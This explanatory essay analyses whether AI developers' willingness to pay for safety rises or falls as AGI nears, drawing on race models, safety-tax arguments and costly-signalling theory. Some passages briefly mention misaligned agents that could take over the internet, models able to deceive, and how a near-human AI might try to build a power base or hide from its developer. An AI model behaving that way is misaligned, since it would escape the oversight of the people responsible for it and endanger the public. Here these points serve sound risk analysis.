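# Whether rising stakes near AGI raise or lower AI developers' willingness to pay for safety

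## What it means for a developer to pay for safety, and which stakes rise near AGI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

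To make AI safer, a developer can test a model for longer, assign researchers to alignment (making the model behave as people intend), guard it against theft, or keep it off the market. All of these take money or time that the company could have used to get ahead of competitors. It is disputed whether developers become more or less willing to give up that money and time as AGI gets closer.

One prediction is that developers will become more willing to pay for safety as AGI nears, because the danger will be harder to ignore and would affect them too. Supporters of this view can cite *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), which reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company would not go public that year because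 it had too much safety work to do.

The opposite prediction is that developers will spend less on safety as the reward gets closer. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) sets out the case. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers will have to outpace competitors to profit from it. Critics told Mills that incentives this large will always outweigh promises of caution.

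### Forms of payment

A developer's willingness to pay for safety is the most it would give up for a given cut in risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* has a similar notion, the "safety budget", which is how much usefulness a developer will sacrifice for safety. A developer with a small budget would adopt safeguards that reduce usefulness only a little. One with a large budget might decline to train or release a model whose risks it cannot reduce.

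A developer can pay for safety with money, staff, computing power, delay or withheld products, and often with several of these at once. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). After training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. It came eleven days after a stock market debut that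 raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the company had new shareholders to answer to.

Weeks, people and chips are hard to add up, so Redwood Research suggests converting them all into lost speed. For example, a safeguard might set a developer back as much as a 20% slowdown of all its labour and computing power would. On that scale, a company that reassigns an engineer loses what the engineer would have built as well as the salary. Outsiders rarely have the figures for such a conversion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but gives no figure for either, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim.

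Some safety work requires no sacrifice. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls safety methods that bring a commercial gain "windfalls", and argues that competition makes them attractive while making costly methods look like waste. A developer that spends heavily on windfalls may still refuse a safety measure that would lose it even one customer.

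### Prize, hazard and rivals

"Rising stakes" usually refers to three changes, which need not happen together. The prize may grow, so that a developer gains more by being first or ahead, whether in revenue, a higher valuation or, in some accounts, global dominance for its home country. The hazard may grow, meaning a higher chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, which may strike every developer whoever causes it. Rivals may also draw closer while the time left before AGI shrinks.

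Some invented numbers help to distinguish them. Suppose a month's delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the developer values avoiding a catastrophe at $500 billion. The delay is then worth $5 billion to the developer. Suppose it also adds five percentage points to the chance of losing a $100 billion prize. The expected loss is also $5 billion, so the developer has no reason to prefer either course. Now change one of these numbers at a time. If the prize doubles, the developer refuses to wait. If the cut in risk doubles, it waits. If a rival catches up, so that the delay adds ten points to the chance of losing instead of five, it refuses to wait.

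In practice, a larger prize also gives a developer more to lose in a catastrophe, and part of the prize arrives early, as revenue that can pay for safety staff. Redwood Research argues that a developer able to progress faster will spend more on safety, provided each extra bit of progress is worth less to it than the last. So a growing prize could lead a company to spend more money on safety while tolerating less delay.

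A growing hazard makes a developer more willing to hold back only to the extent that holding back would reduce the hazard. If a rival would cause the same disaster a month later, holding back achieves little, however terrible the disaster. In the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), a catastrophe that all players share does not affect their decisions, though Tan also discusses a model in which a large enough danger makes cooperation stable.

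Closer competition mostly reduces developers' spending on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that fierce competition draws human and AI labour away from safety research and into capabilities. In the formal model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies that bring developers' capabilities closer together lead them to cut corners when safety measures greatly reduce performance. If the measures reduce performance only slightly, developers stay safe even when their capabilities are nearly equal.

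A developer can therefore give up some of its lead for safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months, assumes the company's leaders would slow down for several months but lean towards proceeding. The roadmap also describes a company that stops scaling altogether, lets competitors overtake it and puts everything into safety, but says this is quite unlikely to be feasible because chief executives will push to stay ahead.

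Delay can also become more useful for safety as AGI gets closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and so gave researchers little to study. He argues that current models give them a great deal to study. If he is right, a developer might accept more delay in 2026 than in 2023 without caring more about safety, because each month of delay would achieve more.

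### What a developer spends and what safety would cost

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely instead of as fast as possible. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* credits the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. According to *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, the tax probably lies somewhere between zero, where the safe version costs nothing extra, and a level impossible to pay, where no safe version can be built and a developer must either deploy an unsafe system or go without. Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers can become willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. If researchers reduce it, spending on safety can fall without developers becoming less willing to pay or systems becoming less safe.

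These quantities are easy to confuse, so a hypothetical example may help. A developer has an annual budget of $1 billion and spends $100 million of it on safety, when building its systems safely would cost $200 million (the safety tax). Some years later, its safety budget has tripled, its total budget has grown tenfold, and the safety tax has grown fivefold.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
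|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | $100 million | $300 million | rose threefold |
| Total budget | $1 billion | $10 billion | rose tenfold |
| Safety's share of the budget | 10% | 3% | fell |
| Safety tax | $200 million | $1 billion | rose fivefold |
| Part of the tax that the developer covers | 50% | 30% | fell |
| Shortfall | $100 million | $700 million | rose sevenfold |

The company can truthfully announce that it has tripled its spending on safety, even though safety gets a smaller share of the budget and the shortfall is seven times as large. The shortfall and the fraction of the tax covered matter most for the level of risk, but they are the hardest to measure because nobody knows the size of the tax.

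The table omits willingness to pay because the other figures do not determine it. Perhaps the developer would have spent $400 million in the early year if someone had shown it a good use for the money, and would refuse to spend more than $300 million now. Its willingness would then have fallen while its spending tripled. The reverse could also be true. A falling share is also weak evidence of neglect, because safety research may not need to grow in step with total spending if most of the new money goes on chips to serve customers.

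Estimates of how much extra time safety requires differ widely. Amodei's September essay suggests that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the lead time available for safety work at different levels of political will: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures them, and two to nine months if a leading company spends its own lead. With less political will than that, safety work gets only a small team with a little computing power.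 Anthropic's six weeks fall just short of the range for a single company, though a company can delay more than once, and Greenblatt has in mind a lead that the company spends on dangerous systems.

### A tax that changes with capability

The fivefold rise in the example was an assumption. How the safety tax changes as AI grows more capable depends on what kind of problem safety is. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) contrasts problems that people solve once, as fire-resistant materials solved much of the problem of burning buildings, with ongoing problems like computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack. The required investment levels off once a problem is solved but keeps climbing for an ongoing one. Many technologies probably mix the two, with a period of heavy investment followed by modest upkeep, so the tax peaks and then settles at a lower long-run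 level. The tax also follows a different curve for each level of risk that people will tolerate, and these curves lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as a ratio of safety investment to capability investment. The choice of unit matters because the tax in the example above rose fivefold in dollars but fell from 22% to 10% of the developer's other spending. If the ratio had risen fivefold, safety would have required about $10.8 billion, more than the company's whole budget.

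For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, somewhat past AGI. AI at about the human level has few ways to cause a catastrophe humanity could not survive, since it would struggle to build an independent base of power or hide from a company looking for it. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers and their AI systems should have worked out much of the theory of how to supervise smarter minds. In between, AI may automate capabilities research well before it automates safety research, partly because capabilities progress is easier to score.

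If this is right, the tax could peak after the period when danger is easiest to see. Clumsy systems fail visibly, but more capable ones may fail less often or less visibly while the cost of making them safe is still rising. A developer that set its safety spending by the number of recent incidents would spend too little at the worst time. However, the timing of the peak is a tentative judgement and concerns only existential risk. In September, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A tax that covers harm on that scale would rise much sooner.

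Even a high peak in the safety tax might be affordable if only a few tasks are dangerous. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* calculates that making 0.1% of an AI system's actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. Keeping the increase this small depends on the developer knowing which actions are dangerous.

### Evidence about a situation that has not fully arrived

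By most accounts AGI has not been built yet, so nobody has observed how developers choose when the stakes are highest. Economists can model the choice by setting the prize, the hazard and the number of rivals and working out what a developer with given aims would do, but the answer is only as reliable as the assumptions. In experiments, real people make the choices, but they play for small sums and no one's survival depends on the result.

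Evidence from companies' conduct comes from the right decision-makers, but at stakes that are still too low. Incident reports are useful because the danger becomes visible on a known date, so we can check what the company gave up afterwards. But there are few of them, and a frightened public and an angry regulator may be pressing the company at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what it was responding to. Spending records cover more years, but they show only what developers spent, not the most they would have spent. A written commitment states in advance what a developer will give up for safety, so it is telling when the developer loosens it just as it starts to require a sacrifice.

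Making a statement requires little sacrifice by comparison. Berkowitz reports that after the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of its willingness to pay for safety than anything it said in September, because Anthropic lost time by delaying.

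This evidence could also go out of date quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will "might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world". If it does, developers' earlier behavior would be a poor guide to what they will do then. Pressure from employees, investors and boards also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Redwood Research points out that a company under pressure from people with other priorities will choose the measures that satisfy them at the lowest cost, and these may do little to reduce the risk. Its safety spending can then rise or fall with the pressure, whatever its leaders think of the danger.

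## Economic models: a bigger prize against a bigger shared danger

Economists' models of a race can show whether a developer would speed up or slow down as the prize or the danger grows. A simple case with two labs is enough to produce some of the main results.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs race for a prize worth V, and each has a 50% chance of winning. The race ends in a catastrophe with probability p, in which case nobody gets the prize and each lab also loses L, which might be the value of its existing business. If one lab slows down, its chance of winning falls to 30% and the probability of catastrophe falls to p/2.

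A lab that races expects 0.5V(1 − p) − pL. A lab that slows expects 0.3V(1 − p/2) − pL/2. Slowing is therefore the better choice when

p(0.35V + 0.5L) > 0.2V.

The right-hand side is what the lab gives up by accepting a lower chance of winning. The left-hand side is what it gains from reducing the danger, which makes the prize more likely to survive and the lab less likely to suffer the loss L. The table gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which slowing benefits the lab.

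| Case | The lab slows if p is above |
|---|---|
| The lab loses only the prize (L = 0) | 57% |
| The extra loss equals the prize (L = V) | 24% |
| From L = V, the prize grows fivefold | 44% |
| From L = V, the extra loss grows fivefold | 7% |
| From L = V, both grow fivefold | 24% |
| L = V, but slowing cuts p by only a tenth | 61% |
| Slowing does not cut p at all | never |

A bigger prize makes the lab less willing to slow, but the threshold never rises above 57%, however large V becomes, because a catastrophe would destroy the prize too. If the prize and the extra loss grow in proportion, the threshold does not change.

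The probability p may also rise as AGI gets closer. Suppose the lab starts with L = V and p = 20%, so it races. If the prize later becomes five times as large, the lab still races if p has risen to 35%, but slows down if p has risen to 50%.

The last two rows show that the size of the prize can matter less than how much a lab reduces the danger by slowing down. If slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, L drops out of the calculation.

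The example also shows why a lab might want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Let V and L both be $100 billion and p be 20%, and assume that if both labs slow, the danger disappears and their chances return to 50% each. Each lab then expects $50 billion if both slow and $20 billion if both race. If only one slows, it expects $17 billion and its rival $53 billion. Whatever the other lab does, a lab expects $3 billion more from racing, so both race, and each expects $30 billion less than if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual explanation for conditional restraint, which is a developer's readiness to slow down or spend more on safety provided that rivals do the same.

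### The prize and the number of competitors

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, several teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines whether there is a disaster. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets the full benefit and the others get the same amount minus a penalty called enmity. Enmity therefore measures how much a team cares about being the winner, and teams take more risks as it rises.

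Each team in that model makes one decision about safety, and the only drawback of more safety is less speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to be catastrophic.

When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size, but they race even when it is larger and achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and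 hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical size. In a market below that size, they make AGI less dangerous because firms can fund safety as well as capabilities, while in a market above it they make AGI more dangerous. This matters because investors tend to put more money into AI companies as the prize grows. Redwood Research's argument that a faster developer will spend more on safety may therefore hold for an industry of two firms but not for one of six, though nobody knows what the critical size is in reality.

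Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also think the model can explain why AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would free a firm from the pressure to keep up, so a purely selfish firm might want one.

### When more danger leads firms to slow down

In the two-lab example, each lab chooses once and cannot react to the other, but real developers watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and examines when the firms would hold back without government intervention.

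The model includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, which may grow as that firm moves further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because an AI system that is already too capable remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

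Fudenberg and Koh assume that, until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. They also assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Take two firms level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, meaning they advance at speed g along with safety, they face no danger. If both race, they advance faster by 1 − g, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but now they face the hazard. Pacing is at least as good for both of them when

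effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which a race from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. If the actual hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

This condition makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a firm has a small lead and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it is out of danger only until the rival catches up, and in the meantime it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This is worth doing only if the hazard is larger than that. There are therefore three regions:

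- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and pacing cannot last. Either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. Firms that expect each other to race will race, and firms that expect each other to pace will pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

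Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example for the middle region. They set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and choose an effective hazard of 0.9. By their formulas, firms that start level each get 0.40 by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing, in units of initial profit. But if a leader slows temporarily and its rival never does, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. So each firm would rather both pace, but would still race if it expected the other to.

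The model gives some support to both predictions about rising stakes. A growing danger moves firms from the racing region towards the pacing region. A growing prize (a larger α) raises both boundaries, so it takes more danger to produce the same restraint. Less obviously, fiercer rivalry (a higher β) lowers the lower boundary if the hazard is constant, because firms that hurt each other more gain less from racing together and so have more reason for mutual restraint.

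Faster safety research also favours pacing. But even firms following this strategy race once they are too far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and would still leave them in danger for a long time. They then face a larger hazard than before and are less willing to pause.

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep a model secret for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing in response. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing only when the secrecy is short enough. If the effective hazard is at or above (1 − g)α, they can sustain it however long the secrecy lasts. Firms can therefore benefit from letting outside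 evaluators see their internal models. A weakness of this analysis is that it treats only deployed systems as dangerous, whereas a company could also lose control of an unreleased one.

### When waiting does not reduce the danger

Tan, in a paper first released in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, two players are close to AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, takes nearly all of its value V. If the AGI is unsafe, both players lose D, no matter who deployed it.

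As a made-up example, suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion, and a safe AGI is worth $50 billion, all of which goes to whoever deploys first. A player that deploys expects to lose $35 billion. A player that lets its rival deploy expects to lose $50 billion, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it deploys instead. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region".

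With these numbers, players deploy once AGI is worth more than $20 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above $120 billion. The suicide region lies in between. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to $200 billion, players still deploy at $20 billion, while the break-even value rises to $220 billion. The region widens even though the players behave exactly as before, because deployment now has a negative expected value over a larger range of AGI values.

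The result depends on what happens when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival immediately deploys an AGI that is just as likely to be unsafe (the bottom row of the two-lab table). In Tan's model, more research time makes AGI safer, so both players would face less danger if both waited. Neither waits, because each expects the other to deploy immediately.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, come close to the opposite conclusion. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Once the perceived danger exceeds the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, although both countries may still accelerate. The difference is that in this model, accelerating makes AGI more dangerous.

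Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while Tan models the last step of the race. If both are right, danger would restrain developers most when AGI is far away and least when a rival is about to deploy it.

In Tan's model, if whoever deployed an unsafe AGI had to pay a further $100 billion that its rival did not, players in the example above would wait until AGI was worth $120 billion instead of $20 billion. Sharing the prize would also make them wait. If the loser got a quarter of the value, players would deploy at $40 billion, and if it got half, neither would have any reason to deploy first.

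### How much slower a common rule would be

None of these models estimates how many months developers would give up, but Gan (2026) attempts to in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe destroys every lab's stake.

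| | Labs race | Labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | One rule for all labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capability research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

The common rule would maximise the labs' joint payoff, so the labs as a group would gain from waiting the extra 51 months. Labs that decide separately move sooner, for two reasons. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each lab ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule.

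Racing is riskier than the common rule because of both the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. Each cause makes the other worse, so the share of the gap in risk due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. The contest accounts for less of the gap when the race is less dangerous. At a probability of 25%, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%.

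Gan took the length of the takeoff and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. He then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, so the 18 months is not a prediction that they will.

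Changing only the prize's share of the stakes, with the strength of the contest fixed, has a very large effect in this model. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of everything the three labs have at stake. If it makes up only a quarter, labs put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it makes up three quarters, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81%.

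Gan varies how much each month of safety research achieves, and labs race faster whether it achieves more or less. If it achieves a quarter more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but because labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. If it achieves a quarter less, the risk would rise to 86% at the original speed, but labs race at the maximum speed and it reaches 89%. Waiting is useful mainly because safety research continues in the meantime, so when that research achieves less, labs gain less from a month of delay, even though the world is more dangerous.

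A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This fall is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, because in their model a credible promise to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, when one lab slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is more than three times the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

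Gan applies the model to the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before, but that it could still make the race safer. In the model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even with all remaining computing power going to capability research. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share would lower the probability to 4%.

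Gan's figures depend heavily on the assumed scenario. A common rule that lasts almost six years is hard to imagine. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition would make labs choose the assumed speed, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan replies that those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model should use a higher number. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, which is a large part of the prize for a real company.

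### Disagreement about the danger

Most of these calculations assume that every developer has the same, correct view of the risk. Developers actually disagree about it, and this changes the results considerably.

In the two-lab example with the extra loss equal to the prize, a lab slows if it thinks the probability of catastrophe is above 24%. If one lab believes the probability is 40% and the other believes it is 10%, the first slows and the second races, which gives the second a 70% chance of winning. So even if most developers become more cautious as the danger grows, the developer that takes the danger least seriously may be the most likely to reach AGI first.

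Developers may also disagree about who is dangerous. Suppose a lab thinks the probability of catastrophe is 25% whoever wins. Slowing down is then slightly better for it than racing, so it slows down. Now suppose it thinks the probability is 10% if it wins and 40% if its rival wins. The average is still 25% when both race, and slowing down still halves both probabilities. But slowing down also makes the more dangerous lab more likely to win, so this lab races. If its rival thinks the same about itself, at least one of them is wrong, but both race.

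Tan calls this the "saviour's trap". In the earlier example with a $10 billion deployment cost and a $100 billion loss, a player that believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50% would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value to it. Here a greater danger speeds up the race, because the more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to deploy before a less careful rival does. This applies most to developers who take the risk seriously, and several of them have given a similar reason for building AGI.

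Doubts about a rival's intentions can do similar damage. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that would both like to stop but think the other might be a "crazy type" that never will. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help. If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it may wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Only very fast detection solves this problem.

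### Other assumptions

The models mostly treat developers as profit-maximising firms, for which a catastrophe means only the end of their profits. In the two-lab example this is close to L = 0, so a lab slows only if the danger is above 57%. Leaders who care about their own lives, or anyone else's, would slow at a much lower level of danger. If they valued avoiding a catastrophe at ten times the prize, 4% would be enough. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that the firms in their model would find it easier to pace if they counted the losses to society. But leaders may also want to win for other reasons, such as fame or power, which would make the prize larger than revenue forecasts suggest.

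Another assumption is that a catastrophe hurts every developer equally. This is reasonable for human extinction but less so for smaller disasters. If a company's AI shut down a hospital network, that company would face lawsuits and lose customers, while its rivals might gain. A developer has more reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on itself, so its care in preventing such failures is weak evidence of how it would treat a danger that everyone shares.

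The number of developers also affects the risk. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and Gan's main case has three. In Gan's model, two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, resulting in a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four labs would race at the maximum speed, raising the probability to 81%. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If it does, individual labs may slow down when there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

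Finally, the models cover delay more than spending. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed speed regardless of what firms do, so they can only increase safety by going slower. Gan also fixes each lab's spending on safety. Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose their safety spending, and in their model the answer depends on the number of competitors. In most of these models, a developer that spent more on safety but refused any delay would therefore count as racing.

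## Theory: when conduct in calm periods predicts conduct in a crisis

Economic models take each developer's aims as given. Outsiders have to guess those aims from what the developer has done so far, mostly in calm periods, when safety measures put it at little competitive disadvantage. But they want to predict how it will act in a high-stakes period, when that disadvantage is large.

### Four things that have to stay the same

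Suppose a developer has been careful for years, and an observer concludes that it will be careful close to AGI. This assumes that its motives, its incentives, the people in charge and the danger they perceive will all stay roughly the same.

Motives may change as power comes within reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle, which the paper calls the type shift problem, is that officials leave and those who stay may come to want different things. Rivals may expect a government to grow more aggressive as dominance becomes achievable. Companies have the same problem, because a cautious chief executive can become less cautious or be replaced by the board.

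Incentives may change even if the people don't, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state's behaviour while others can punish it may reveal little about its behaviour once they can't, and sums that seem large today may seem trivial if AI makes the economy grow very fast. A $1 billion fine is a tenth of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but a thousandth for one that earns $1 trillion. The standard theory of how past conduct affects later conduct is that of repeated games, in which players "repeatedly make the same decision in the same environment" (Rasmusen 2005, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*). But two decisions about releasing a model, made three years apart, may have little in common.

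Perceived danger can rise or fall. A developer that delayed its early models out of fear may relax after several uneventful releases. One that dismissed the danger as speculation may start to believe in it after a bad test result. A developer may therefore be more or less cautious in a crisis than its conduct in calm periods suggests.

### Why cheap good conduct reveals little

Even if all four assumptions hold, a good record may be uninformative because it was easy to achieve. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that most treaties ask for only "modest departures" from what states would have done anyway. States usually comply even though violators rarely face punishment, but this is therefore weak evidence for other scholars' conclusion that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues imagine a school official who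 finds that orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts after losing three quarters of their rehearsals, which may be because they switched to easier pieces.

AI developers also choose which commitments they take on, since they write most of their own safety rules. Downs and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement by how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. A rule that requires two weeks of testing before release scores zero on that measure if engineers need those two weeks to prepare the servers anyway.

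Suppose a developer is equally likely to be committed, meaning it would pay for safety even at high stakes, or opportunistic, meaning it pays only when doing so is profitable. If both types always comply with a cheap rule, an observer who has seen the developer comply a hundred times should still think it 50% likely to be committed.

Now suppose the developer faces a costly test, such as holding back a finished product while a rival launches. A committed developer always passes, and an opportunist passes 20% of the time. If half of 100 developers are committed, 50 committed developers and 10 opportunists would pass, so one pass raises the probability of commitment to 50/60, or 83%. A second pass would raise it to 96% if the two results were independent. They may not be, because an opportunist that passed once to please a regulator would probably do so again.

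The rate at which opportunists pass, 20% here, is also likely to rise with the prize. An opportunist passes a test when being trusted is worth more to it than what it gives up to pass, and trust is worth more when it keeps the developer in the race for a bigger prize. If opportunists passed 80% of the time, one pass would raise the probability of commitment only to 56%.

In practice, a committed developer sometimes breaks an easy rule by accident, and it may fail a demanding test because the test requires a bigger sacrifice than even a committed developer will make. The table uses rates that allow for both kinds of lapse, which makes them more realistic, though they are still invented.

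| What the observer sees | How often a committed developer does this | How often an opportunist does this | Probability of commitment, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a cheap rule | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Breaks a cheap rule | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Passes a costly test | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Fails a costly test | 30% | 80% | 27% |

A developer's conduct in a calm period is most informative when it skips a cheap safeguard and least informative when it adopts one. A developer that won't spend $1 million on a given cut in risk will presumably not spend $1 billion on the same cut. If it does spend the $1 million, that shows only that its limit is at least $1 million. However, a developer might skip a cheap safeguard because it was useless, so the inference depends on the safeguard having been worth its price.

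### Signals an opportunist would not copy

Political scientists call an action a costly signal if its cost gives observers a reason to believe the sender. Patell and Guest use a four-part classification from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied to AI. The classification sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it.

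| Signal | When the sender pays | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for outside verification every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits by breaking a promise |

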